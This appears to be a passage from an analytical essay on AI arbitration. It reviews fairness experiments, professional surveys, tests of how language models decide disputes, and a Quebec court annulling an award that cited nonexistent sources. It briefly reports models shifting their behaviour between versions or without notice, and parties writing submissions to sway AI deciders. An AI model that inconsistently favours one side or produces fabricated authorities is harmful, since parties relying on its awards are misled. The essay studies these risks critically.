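*Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) describes several ways to measure how people react to algorithms. Researchers can let participants choose between a human and an algorithm, see how closely they follow each one's advice, or ask them to rate the decisions for fairness and trustworthiness. The main experiments on AI judges use fairness ratings.

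### A refund refused by an algorithm

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two such experiments, run before chatbots based on language models were widely available. In the first, in September 2020, each of 1,710 American adults read one story about a man called John Smith who loses a legal case. In one version, John buys a $2,500 camera online and finds a smudge on the lens. The seller refuses a refund, and the purchase terms send the dispute to arbitration. In the other versions, John asks for bail on a drugs charge or for a lighter sentence for manslaughter.

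The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether people could understand how the decision was made. They described both the human and the algorithm as highly competent. Participants rated how much they agreed that the procedure was fair, on a scale from 1 to 7. On average, they rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower than the human. A hearing raised ratings by 0.30 points, and an understandable decision raised them by 0.31.

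The table gives the average ratings for each type of case, calculated from the study's regression results.

| Case | Human decides | Algorithm decides | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera refund | 3.59 | 3.24 | 0.35 |
| Bail | 4.63 | 4.22 | 0.41 |
| Manslaughter sentence | 4.97 | 4.42 | 0.56 |

The type of case affected the ratings much more than the type of decider. Participants rated an algorithm that gave John the maximum sentence as fairer than a human arbitrator who refused him a refund. They may have felt that an armed robber deserved his sentence but that a customer with a smudged lens deserved his money back. Or they may have disliked the seller's terms, which forced John into arbitration. In either case, the ratings partly reflect the result or the contract, although participants were asked about the procedure. Because John never won, the experiment can't show whether people also mind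 an algorithm that decides in their favour.

The gap looks larger in the more serious cases, but the differences could easily be due to chance. The gap in the sentencing case could plausibly be from about 0.25 points smaller to 0.65 points larger than the gap in the refund case. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that stakes don't matter.

The second experiment, in March 2021, used only the bail story, with 5,086 participants. The gap was 0.58 points, about a third of a standard deviation. This difference is clear, but ratings varied far more from person to person. The type of decider and the presence of a hearing together explained only about 3% of the variation in ratings.

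A hearing added 0.29 points and an understandable decision added 0.30, which together roughly equal the gap between the human judge and the algorithm. Participants therefore rated an algorithm that offered both about as highly as a human judge who offered neither, which Chen and colleagues call "algorithmic offsetting". The algorithm still falls short of a human judge who offers both. But for a dispute over an $80 lamp, a human who doesn't hold a hearing may be the realistic comparison, since eBay employees decide refund claims without one.

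To find the causes of the gap, the researchers also asked participants how accurate and thorough the decider was, how well it understood John's perspective, and whether John would feel he had been able to make his arguments. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap, beliefs about thoroughness for 27%, beliefs about understanding for 12%, and beliefs about John's feeling able to make his arguments for only 2%.

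These percentages depend on a strong assumption, because the researchers did not vary participants' beliefs. Someone who dislikes algorithms might call one inaccurate for that reason. But if the percentages are roughly right, good evidence of accuracy could narrow the gap considerably. A provider's assurance might not be enough, because participants still doubted the algorithm's accuracy after reading that it could predict the relevant risks "to a very high degree of accuracy".

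### Giving the loser a reason

Henning and Langenbach tested the effect of giving reasons for a decision in a study of 4,250 people in Germany. Each participant read three stories about official decisions: an asylum seeker's request to move closer to his sister, a mother's application for a bilingual daycare place, and a student's application for a master's degree. Either a human or an automated system decided, and the explanation ranged from none to a detailed account of the applicant's case.

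In the cracked lamp case, the least informative explanation would be that the decision followed the applicable rules. A slightly better one would state the rule, for example that buyers must show the damage happened before delivery. A causal explanation would be that the buyer lost because her photograph, dated two weeks after the lamp arrived, didn't show this. A counterfactual explanation would be, for example, that a photograph taken on the day of delivery could have changed the result.

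Participants rated the automated system as less fair overall. Explanations that dealt with the individual case raised both deciders' ratings, but they raised the automated system's more, which narrowed the gap and in some cases nearly closed it.

By contrast, Chen and colleagues found that an understandable decision helped humans and algorithms about equally. But participants in the American experiments learned only that someone could trace the decision through a flowchart, while the German participants saw an actual explanation. That may have been better evidence that the system had considered the applicant's case.

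Henning and Langenbach review other research in which people sometimes preferred automated decisions, for instance in traffic control and university admissions. Yet their own study found the usual gap in favor of human decisions in admissions too. Details such as what the system decides and how researchers describe it may therefore matter more than the general subject. None of the three German stories involves an opponent. In a dispute between a buyer and a seller, both read the same reasons, and an explanation that satisfies one may annoy the other.

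### Human sign-off

The experiments on human sign-off are more relevant to existing services. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 participants evaluated decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration. Each decision came from a human alone, an algorithm alone, or a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say. Human review eliminated the perceived fairness gap between human and algorithmic decisions, even when the reviewer did very little.

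The project varied whether the human judge reviewed the algorithm's recommendation thoroughly or briefly, according to NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, which announced a seminar on the research. On average, participants did not penalise the judge for a brief review.

This should reassure the American Arbitration Association, whose arbitrators sign every award, but it is worrying for anyone who relies on public opinion to keep providers honest. If people are as satisfied with five minutes of review as with three hours, a provider that cuts the time will not lose their approval. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues call this risk "human-washing", where token oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate.

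The average also hides a difference between groups. Human review fully closed the fairness gap among White and conservative participants, but only partly closed it among Black liberals. An earlier summary from the University of Hong Kong, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, reports that Black participants rated the mixed procedure as less fair than White participants did. A provider that tested its service mostly on White participants could wrongly conclude that human review satisfies everyone.

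A smaller experiment had a similar result. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) told each of 264 participants that a legal decision came from a human, an AI or both together. Participants rated the AI's decision as significantly less fair in its procedure and in how it treated people, and the joint decision as about as fair as the human's. If the three groups were equal in size, each had only 88 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference between joint and human decisions as large as the gap in the 2021 bail experiment. It supports the larger study but adds little precision.

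### Choosing a decider with money at stake

Participants risk no money when they rate a decision-maker, so their ratings may not predict what they would choose with their own money at stake. In a 2015 paper on "algorithm aversion", Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey let participants stake a bonus on the forecasts of either an algorithm or a person. Participants who had watched the algorithm make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the human. This suggests that a good average record might not make up for the damage that one well-publicised bad award could do to an arbitration provider.

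People who stake a bonus on a forecast want it to be accurate, but a party with a bad case in a dispute wants the decider to make a mistake. Suppose the lamp supplier knows that it owes the builder $24,000. An AI that is right 90% of the time gives the supplier a 10% chance of avoiding payment, while a human arbitrator who is right 75% of the time gives it a 25% chance. A supplier that believes these figures should refuse the AI because the AI is more accurate.

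An experiment could separate this motive from distrust by having participants choose a decider before they learn which side of the dispute they are on, when they have no reason to hope for mistakes. If they still chose the less accurate human, they would be giving up money to avoid the machine. The same participants could choose again after learning their side and seeing the evidence. Comparing the two choices would also show how consent given in advance differs from consent given after a dispute has arisen, among people who understand what they are agreeing to.

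### What arbitration professionals think

Surveys of people who work in arbitration show more resistance to machine-drafted decisions than the sign-off experiments do. Queen Mary University of London questioned 2,402 people for the *2025 International Arbitration Survey* (2025), sponsored by the law firm White & Case. The researchers asked whether it was appropriate for arbitrators to use AI to help with certain tasks, assuming the arbitrators would oversee the process and review the output.

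| Task | Share who found AI assistance appropriate |
|---|---|
| Calculating damages and costs | 77% |
| Summarising submissions or evidence | 66% |
| Drafting procedural parts of awards | 60% |
| Assessing the merits or accuracy of submissions or evidence | 31% |
| Drafting the reasoning | 23% |

The AI Arbitrator does both tasks at the bottom of the table. At least 80% of arbitrators and of lawyers who represent parties objected to AI drafting the reasons, even if a human checked them. But participants in the sign-off experiments saw little wrong with an algorithm recommending the whole decision.

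Several explanations are possible. Professionals may understand better how a draft can shape the thinking of the person who reviews it. One respondent said that even summarising the facts is part of deciding. Professionals also earn their living from this work. The questions were different too, and a person can think a task is inappropriate for AI but still rate the resulting procedure as fair.

Few of the respondents were likely to be parties to a dispute. According to a review on the site Conflict of Laws, *The 2025 International Arbitration Survey* (2025), 35% were mainly lawyers for the parties, 17% arbitrators and 14% both. Only 3%, or about 70 people, were in-house lawyers, who work for the companies in dispute. The survey is therefore a good guide to what a company's outside lawyer might advise, but not to what the company would choose for itself.

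The American Arbitration Association's September 2026 survey with Jus Mundi, which also covered arbitration professionals, found more trust in AI among people who regularly use it. This could be because people who already trust AI are more likely to start using it. For example, if 50 of 100 arbitrators trust AI, and 40 of them start using it but only 10 of the other 50 do, then 80% of users will trust AI, compared with 20% of non-users, even though nobody's opinion has changed.

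This kind of self-selection is likely to be strong when few people use AI, because the regular users are probably enthusiasts to begin with. *Reports of my depth are greatly exaggerated*, published in the Daily Journal in January 2026, described a law professor's survey from about a year earlier in which only 13% of arbitrators used AI tools and a quarter of respondents were at least somewhat open to them.

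A survey of legal professionals in Britain gives less support to the view that experience with AI creates trust. LexisNexis surveyed 543 of them in mid-2026, of whom 94% had adopted generative AI. Its *Scaling up* reports that regular use had done little to ease their worries about inaccurate output, and that those worries may even be growing. These findings don't refute the view either, because if the last people to adopt AI are the most sceptical, the average user can become more worried while each individual grows more confident.

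The sponsors have commercial interests in these results. The American Arbitration Association sells AI arbitration, so it benefits if hesitant lawyers believe they will come to trust the software once they try it. LexisNexis sells AI tools linked to legal sources, and in its survey, 81% of lawyers said they feel more comfortable with that kind of tool. The association also publishes less flattering findings. In its *Most Organizations Have AI Governance; Few Say It Works in Practice*, 87% of respondents said their organisation had some form of AI governance, but only 22% said it was working effectively.

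A randomised trial would be a better test of whether use creates trust. Researchers could measure the trust of 200 arbitrators who don't use AI, give half of them a tool and training, and measure everyone's trust again six months later. They would also need to ask separately about summarising documents and drafting awards.

The respondents in all these surveys were professionals. The experiments provide better evidence about the general public, since Chen and colleagues matched their 2020 and 2021 samples to the US population by age, gender, race and politics, and Henning and Langenbach matched theirs to the German population by age, gender and education. But those participants judged a specific story, so their answers don't measure general public support for AI arbitration.

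### Whether AI summaries make parties feel heard

The American Arbitration Association bases one of its main claims on research about procedural justice. In its podcast *MAICON 2025 Highlights*, recorded shortly before the AI Arbitrator opened, Bridget McCormack, then the association's president, argued that parties feel heard when they check the software's summary of their case. People who feel heard, she said, will accept bad news and still gain confidence in the process. She acknowledged that the research was about courts, but said "it's no different here". She made a similar argument in *Modernizing a 100-year-old business model with AI*, an interview published by McKinsey, which helped build the product.

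Neither interview includes data from people who used the service. The claim is plausible and has some support from Chen and colleagues, who found that a hearing before an algorithm raises fairness ratings. In the larger experiment, a hearing added about 0.23 points when an algorithm decided and 0.36 when a human did, but the gap between the two could be due to chance. In those stories, however, John spoke to a computer that assessed his credibility and emotions. The AI Arbitrator works only from documents, so its parties correct a written summary instead.

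John's opportunity to speak explained only 2% of the gap, which also suggests that making people feel heard would do little to close the gap between a machine and a human. The summaries might help more by persuading people that the software was thorough, since beliefs about thoroughness explained 27% of the gap. A supplier who sees all four of its arguments restated correctly has evidence that the software didn't overlook one. McCormack's own example fits this explanation better than the one about feeling heard. As a judge, she often met parties who complained that a lower court had not ruled on one of their issues and wondered if it had stopped reading.

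The summaries could also backfire. If the supplier corrects a delivery date and then receives an award that ignores the correction, it may feel worse than if nobody had asked. The person who checks the summary may also not be the one who needs to feel heard. For a company, a lawyer often does the checking, and the owner who has to pay the award may never see the summary.

To test the claim, the association could randomly assign parties in documents-only cases to three groups. One would receive an AI summary to correct, another a summary written by the arbitrator, and the third no summary. The rest of the procedure, including who decides, would have to be identical. Researchers would ask the parties before and after the award how well they had been heard, and analyse the losers' answers separately. They would also record whether each loser paid on time or went to court. Comparing the first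 and third groups would show whether the AI summaries help, and comparing the first two would show whether it matters who writes them.

If 70% of losers normally pay without enforcement, the trial would need about 290 losers in each group to have a good chance of detecting an increase to 80%, far more than the AI Arbitrator's early caseload could supply. But McCormack told McKinsey that the association handles about half a million cases a year, so it could add the summaries to some of its ordinary arbitrations, in which a human decides without an AI draft. This would test the summaries alone, so it could not show whether they also help people accept a machine-drafted award.

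### Ratings and real losses

Participants in Chen and colleagues' 2020 and 2021 experiments judged what happened to John and lost nothing themselves. Someone who finds an algorithm slightly unfair to John may be furious when it refuses her own refund, or may care much more about the $80 than about the procedure. We also can't convert a gap of 0.58 points on a seven-point scale into a number of unpaid awards. Tyler's link between fairness and compliance doesn't help, because he asked people how often they broke everyday laws, such as those on speeding and parking, not whether they paid what a court ordered.

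The researchers also assigned each participant a decider at random. This is the right way to measure the decider's effect, but people who opt in to AI arbitration are not a random group. If 80% of people rated the algorithm 0.72 points lower and the other 20% saw no difference, the average gap would be the 0.58 points that Chen and colleagues found. If only that 20% agreed to AI arbitration, there would be no gap among the people using it. If people consented in advance through terms of service, nearly everyone would be included and the full gap would apply.

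Choosing the procedure could change how a loser reacts. A supplier that picked the AI may feel obliged to accept the result, or may blame itself and look for a way to avoid complying. An experiment that assigns participants to a human or AI decision-maker can't detect either effect.

What counts as compliance also varies between systems. An eBay seller who loses a claim pays whether or not the decision seems fair, because eBay takes the money. Sellers' sense of unfairness would show up in appeals, complaints or closed accounts. The lamp supplier can refuse to pay, but it may pay an award it thinks deeply unfair because resisting, like appealing, would cost more than it could expect to save. Prompt payment would therefore be weak evidence that the supplier accepted the decision, unless researchers also asked why it paid and whether it would agree to AI adjudication again.

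## Tests of how AI models decide disputes

Chen and colleagues told the people in their fairness experiments that the algorithm was highly competent. Parties who agree to be bound by a real algorithm can't assume that it is. They need to know how it decides disputes like theirs, and whether it will still decide them the same way when a dispute arises.

### Ninety-nine claims against a cryptocurrency exchange

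Lemon, a cryptocurrency exchange in Latin America, sends some of its customers' complaints to Kleros, a service in which randomly selected panels of paid crowd jurors decide who wins. The complaints concern unauthorised withdrawals, failed transfers and disputed charges. In 2026, members of the Kleros team gave 99 of these cases to AI models, along with the decision rules the jurors had used. They published the results in Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*.

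| Model | Consumer wins | Lemon wins |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 3 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 85 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 94 |

Every model found for Lemon in at least 85 cases, so the article goes too far in concluding that different models can have "opposite leanings". The choice of model would still matter a lot to a customer, whose chance of winning was more than four times as high with Opus 4.7 as with ChatGPT.

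Opus 4.8, the next version of Opus 4.7, reached the same decision as Opus 4.7 in 88 of the 99 cases (89%). This is weak evidence of consistency, because a program that always found for Lemon would have agreed with Opus 4.7 in 85. Of the 14 customers who won under Opus 4.7, ten lost under Opus 4.8, while only one customer moved from losing to winning. Lemon's win rate rose from 86% to 95%.

If the two versions were identical and the 11 changes were random variation, each change would be equally likely to favour the company or the customer. At least ten of the 11 would then favour the same side in 24 of 2,048 possible outcomes, or about 1.2% of the time. The article reports no repeat runs of the same version, so some of the changes may be ordinary variation, but ordinary variation is unlikely to explain such a lopsided split.

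The models' reasoning supports this. One customer disputed a charge of roughly $60 on a card unused since 2022, and pointed out that Lemon had no authentication records to show that the customer had made the payment. Opus 4.7 treated this as strong initial evidence of fraud and found for the customer. Opus 4.8 accepted that Lemon's defence was weak but ruled that the customer still bore the burden of proof. It reasoned that a payment to a legitimate processor fitted a data breach elsewhere better than a proven failure by Lemon.

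Either approach is defensible, but the customer could hardly have obtained Lemon's authentication records. A contract or statute normally settles who has to prove what, but here that changed with a software update. The newer version also interpreted ambiguous contract terms in Lemon's favour, whereas courts often interpret them against the company that wrote them.

Kleros's founder, its research director and a member of its supervisory board wrote the article. Kleros sells decisions by panels of people, so it benefits if a single AI model looks unreliable, although the team has published its data for others to check. The experiment also can't show which version was right. Opus 4.7 came closer to the jurors' results than ChatGPT did, but the jurors may have been too generous. Newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, have since appeared, so the figures are better evidence that versions differ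 than of how a current model would decide.

Other tests on real disputes have the same problem. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) used 259 disputes from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events and a vote settles arguments about who won. Every model tested agreed with the voters in at least 71% of cases. But the study mentions possible bias and manipulation in the voting, so a model that disagreed with the voters was not necessarily wrong.

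### Models and federal judges

Researchers can write invented cases that have a right answer. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that other researchers had already tested on 31 US federal judges. Versions of the appeal differed in whether an earlier decision supported the conviction and whether the defendant was remorseful or had mocked the tribunal. Only the earlier decision was supposed to matter legally.

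When precedent supported the conviction but the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while the judges did so about 40% of the time. GPT-4o's results were closer to those of law students who had taken the same test, which is why Posner and Saran hesitate to call it the better judge. It also had an easier file to read, because it worked from a summary of the trial judgment, which was too long for it in full.

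The researchers then told GPT-4o that real judges are influenced by sympathy and that it should be too. It still dismissed the defendant's remorse as irrelevant, but precedent no longer had a clear effect on its decisions. An arbitration provider that adjusts its instructions to fix one fault could similarly change another part of the decision without noticing.

The follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), used a more ordinary case. A passenger hurt in a car crash has suffered $750,000 of pain and other non-economic harm. Kansas law would cap her damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law would not, so the court must decide which state's law applies. In half the versions, the court sits in Wyoming, which has a fixed rule of applying the law of the place where the accident happened. In the others, it sits in South Dakota, which has a looser standard of applying the law of the state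 with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Posner and Saran took that to mean the state where both parties lived.

| Decider | Decisions matching the designers' answer |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

The judges did better than their 52% suggests. Posner and Saran doubt that a judge who applied the law of the place of the accident under South Dakota's standard made a mistake, because the standard leaves room for judgment. Wyoming's rule leaves much less room, and the study's results indicate that judges applying it averaged about 77% across the four versions of the case. They departed from the rule mostly when it would have capped a sympathetic plaintiff's damages. They also had only 50 minutes and no clerks.

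Some judges may have thought the cap unjust and looked for a way around it. A builder and a supplier who want their contract applied as written might therefore prefer GPT-5, while an injured customer might prefer the judge. Parties can't choose sensibly unless they know how the model tends to decide.

GPT-4.1 always applied the law of the state where both people lived, which was right in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming one. Different judges make different mistakes, so a party may get a judge who doesn't make the one that would hurt their case. If one model decides every case, everyone in the same position loses. GPT-4.1 was also newer than GPT-4o, which did far better, so a clause promising OpenAI's newest model would not have guaranteed an improvement.

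### The Arbitrus.ai founders' test

Arbitrus.ai is meant to issue binding awards without human sign-off, so evidence of its quality matters more than it does for a service whose drafts a person reviews. Gandall and colleagues had a language model write briefs for both sides in 100 invented disputes, ran them through the system and themselves graded the opinions it wrote. They found no invented facts or citations, and every opinion resolved the dispute. Two opinions relied on sources that did not fit. One was about how to divide a partnership's profits but cited a case about whether a partnership existed, which neither side disputed.

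No invented citations in 100 opinions is a good result, though a system that invented citations in 3% of its opinions would pass such a test about one time in 20. Arbitrus.ai retrieves cases from a database, which probably helps. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) found that when 15 models had no access to sources, only about half of the legal rules they cited were correct. Invented citations matter to the parties partly because losers have begun to challenge awards over them.

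The test did not measure whether the right side won, which is its main weakness. An opinion in favor of the wrong party could still get full marks if it answered the question and cited relevant law. Respondents won 66 of the 100 disputes, including 10 of the 12 about insurance. The founders accept that this could indicate bias, but think it more likely that the claimants' arguments had less basis in law. Their data cannot show which explanation is correct, because nobody decided in advance who should win.

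The graders were also checking a product their own company sells, which is another reason to doubt the results. The paper describes seven of the scenarios in detail and labels one a health insurance denial, but the briefs are about a technology licence. A wrong label would not change an award, but the procedure required a person to check the labels, so the mistake suggests that the checking was not very careful. Grades from an outsider who did not know which system wrote each opinion would be much stronger evidence.

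A party would also find it hard to know what it was agreeing to. In Arbitrus.ai, several statistical classifiers vote on who wins, and language models then write the reasons. The founders do not name the language models, partly because the best choice may change. They also suggest adapting the grading to clients' preferences, such as an insurer's preference for citing the policy. They say that training on an industry's preferences works better than instructions alone. Adapting the system this way might be harmless in a dispute between two insurers, but a policyholder would have good reason to object.

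### Repeat runs and different wording

An AI model can name different winners when it is asked to decide the same dispute more than once. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, summarised 500 American appeals in which the judges had disagreed, and asked three models who should win. They asked each model each question 20 times in identical words, with the settings that minimise randomness. Claude 3.5 named different winners on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%.

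Those models are now old, and the questions were deliberately hard. GPT-5 gave the same answer in every run of each version of the car crash case, where the law was clearer. A legal expert who compared pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis, only differences in how the models had weighed the arguments.

Suppose a model decides the same dispute between a builder and a supplier 20 times and finds for the builder in 14. A supplier that loses on a single run would have about a 30% chance of winning on another. A human arbitrator might also have decided differently on another day, but nobody can test that. The supplier may be able to rerun the case through the model and produce decisions in its favour. A provider could reduce this problem by running each case many times, taking the majority result and telling the parties how close it was.

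Changing the wording can have a larger effect. In *Prompting from the bench* (2025), researchers asked 15 models whether legal language covered each of 138 scenarios, and varied only how they phrased the question. In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, at least one rephrasing changed the model's answer. This is a demanding test, because one awkward phrasing is enough to fail it. *JudgeSense* (2026) used a fairer comparison, though not on legal cases. It gave 25 AI judges two versions of the same instructions and allowed for how often each judge's answers varied when the wording stayed the same. Rewording still reduced agreement on all four tasks, but the effect was large enough to matter in practice on only two.

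An arbitration provider can use the same question in every case, but it can't standardise how the parties write. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) rewrote customer complaints in the voices of different kinds of people. The remedies changed even after the researchers removed rewrites that had altered the facts. For GPT-4o-mini, for example, the average gap linked to social status was only about 0.045 of a step on the scale of remedies, but large changes in individual cases can cancel out in an average. Parties may also deliberately write their submissions to influence the model.

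### Updates, and changes without an update

Changing the version of a model can affect its decisions more than changing its instructions. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compared different models' decisions on whether to accept the same research papers. Like adjudication, this task requires applying a standard to a file. Under one set of instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 95% of the papers and Opus 5.5 accepted 21%. Changing the instructions moved a model's acceptance rate by at most 25 percentage points, while the gap between versions was always at least 43. Even after being told that about 30% of papers are usually accepted, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%.

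*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) measured how often items moved into or out of the top 30% for three families of models. Switching versions caused between 12 and 35 percentage points more movement than running the same version twice, so random variation does not explain all of the changes. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that all five updates changed how harshly models marked essays, but the direction varied even within one company's models. Parties therefore cannot predict whom the next update will favour.

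A model can also change while its name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The provider could assign that name to a new version of the model. But *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that one measure of bias halved over seven weeks in a model with a fixed version identifier, and found no notice of a change from the provider. By contrast, when *Same Facts, Different Remedy* repeated its test days later, GPT-4o-mini made the same decision on about 97% of identical texts.

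### Choosing a model as choosing an arbitrator

Suppose a marketplace's terms, accepted in 2026, send disputes to "the provider's current model", and a buyer's lamp arrives broken in 2028. She has agreed to let a model decide her dispute that did not exist when she accepted the terms. A clause that names an ordinary arbitration provider also leaves the arbitrator unknown, but both sides can usually object to a particular person once a dispute arises. Naming an exact version of the model is clearer, but the developer may have retired it by the time a dispute arises.

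The marketplace, as a repeat player, could run its old disputes through several models and name the one that favors it most. If a company has 10,000 disputes a year over $80 each, and switching models raises its win rate by as much as Lemon's rose, it might win about 909 more disputes and keep about $73,000 more a year without changing its refund policy.

The Wolters Kluwer article proposes treating models as the arbitration community treats arbitrators. Providers would disclose the model and version, institutions would keep lists of approved models, and parties could challenge a model that seemed biased. Disclosure is the easiest of these to arrange, but a version number is little use to a party unless someone has published how that version decides similar cases. An institution that keeps a list could test each new version on a fixed set of old disputes before approving it, publish the results,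 and repeat the test regularly in case the model changes but its name doesn't.

Challenging a model for bias is harder. A buyer with one claim cannot show that the model favours companies, and even a 95% win rate for companies does not prove bias if most of the claims against them are weak. A consumer group could make a better case by testing the model on disputes with known answers. Parties could also agree in advance that either may withdraw from the AI procedure if the model has changed since they signed. This would bring agreement to a clause that names a model much closer to informed consent.

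The article's most ambitious proposal is to replace the single model with a panel, perhaps of dozens, like the large citizen juries of ancient Athens. This works well if the models make different mistakes. If three models are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time when their errors are independent, but still only 80% when they always make the same mistakes.

In practice, AI models often make the same mistakes. When several models got one of the Colombian multiple-choice questions wrong, Manrique and colleagues found that they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. With three wrong answers to choose from, random guesses would match about a third of the time. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models, so a panel can protect parties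 who don't know which model is best from relying on a weaker one.

Adding more models helps less than the comparison with Athens suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated that nine models on a text-classification task were equivalent to only about 2.2 independent ones. The calculation divides the number of models, *k*, by 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*, where *r* is the average correlation between their errors (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical). With *r* at 0.39, nine models give 9 ÷ 4.12, or about 2.2. At that correlation, the result stays below 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6, however many models are added.

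People's errors overlap too, but apparently less. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among human forecasters. By the same formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1. Unanimity among models is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. In a mock trial described in UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025), ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all acquitted a teenager. The case was based on a real one in which the judge had found the defendant guilty. The models may have been right, but their three verdicts are only slightly stronger evidence of that than one would have been.

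Approved lists could make this worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer, so panels drawn only from a list of the best models would be less independent.

The Lemon cases allow a rough test of whether a panel would have helped consumers. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 both found for the consumer in the same four cases, and ChatGPT found for the consumer in only three cases overall. A majority of the three models would have found for the consumer in at least four cases and at most seven, compared with 14 for Opus 4.7 alone. The panel would have corrected Opus 4.7 if it was too generous. But if the other two models were too strict, the panel would have outvoted the only model that was right, and the award would have looked more trustworthy because three models had considered it. Adding a person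 who decides before seeing the models' answers would probably add more independent judgment than a fourth model would, but it would also bring back much of the cost that AI arbitration is supposed to save.

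## Awards challenged because of AI use

Courts see only the cases in which a losing party noticed something wrong and paid to challenge it, while tests on models can reveal mistakes that the loser would never notice. In the best-documented challenges so far, a human arbitrator or judge used AI, or allegedly did, and nothing suggests that the parties had agreed to it.

### ARIHQ v. Santé Québec

The Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026) appears to be the first judgment anywhere to set aside an AI-drafted award, according to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*. The dispute began when Osman, a company that provides residential care for adults, claimed about C$1.2 million from a Montreal health authority for beds it said it had made available for years without being paid.

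A 2018 agreement governed such disputes. It required written notice within 90 days and sent unresolved disputes to one arbitrator, whom the two sides would choose together from a list of ten. The authority gave its last refusal on 3 November 2021, so by its count Osman's side had until about 1 February 2022. ARIHQ, the association that represents care providers like Osman, sent the notice on 1 August 2024, two and a half years after that date. In August 2025, after a half-day hearing, the arbitrator dismissed the claim because of the delay, without deciding whether the authority owed the money.

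His legal analysis relied on five sources, none of which existed: an academic article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitration award. The reference numbers of the three court decisions led to unrelated cases. The award also cited other cases, but only where it summarised the parties' arguments.

Osman and ARIHQ asked the court to annul the award on two grounds. They first argued that the 90-day limit was invalid, because Quebec law gives people three years to sue for breach of contract and forbids them to agree on a different limitation period. Justice Martin Sheehan rejected this argument because a Quebec court cannot annul an award for a legal mistake, even about a rule that the parties can't waive, unless the result itself conflicts with fundamental principles of public policy. He also thought the time limit was acceptable, because it set a condition for bringing a claim and did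 not shorten the period for suing. Quebec's Court of Appeal had already enforced a similar 120-day notice requirement against a building contractor.

A real precedent supported the arbitrator's result, although he had cited invented ones. His reasoning was still doubtful because he had called the deadline a "forfeiture" clause, and Sheehan said that under Quebec law only legislation can create a forfeiture period.

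The second ground succeeded. Sheehan held that parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to expect that person to make the decision and write the reasons. He concluded that the arbitrator had probably delegated his authority and failed to check the output, because every source in the arbitrator's own analysis was fictitious. The health authority objected that nobody had produced expert evidence of AI use, but Sheehan did not require any because a civil court needs only to find that a fact is more likely than not.

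Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* quotes a different account by the arbitrator from Global Arbitration Review. He said that he wrote the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, which he did not check. If that is true, the software did not decide who won, and "delegation" is a strong word for what happened. But Sheehan had another concern, and quoted the Court of Appeal's observation that decision-makers often discover a first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it. An arbitrator who had looked for real cases might have found that they supported the opposite result. Liu and Li have a similar worry about judges in Shenzhen.

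Osman did not win any money. The court ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days. That person could dismiss the claim for the same reason, although another arbitrator had apparently reached a different conclusion on the same issue.

### Minor and central reliance on AI

Sheehan did not forbid arbitrators to use AI. He accepted that they may use research assistants, clerks, and help with translation or citations, as long as they remain responsible for writing the reasons. He also said an award might survive if the AI use was minimal or concerned a less important issue. A court has to decide how serious the breach was, whether it damaged the integrity of the proceedings, and how far it affected the award.

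Suppose an arbitrator orders a lamp supplier to pay for lamps that cracked in transit. She cites six real cases on who bears that risk and one invented case on the interest rate. A court would probably uphold her award. If the six cases on risk were also invented, the court would probably set the award aside, even if a lawyer could find real cases that supported the same result.

Sheehan thought the result in Osman's case was legally acceptable but still held that the breach had probably affected the outcome. These findings are consistent, because a result can be acceptable in law even if the arbitrator might have reached a different one after reading real cases. But the second finding is partly guesswork, since nobody knows what this arbitrator would have decided.

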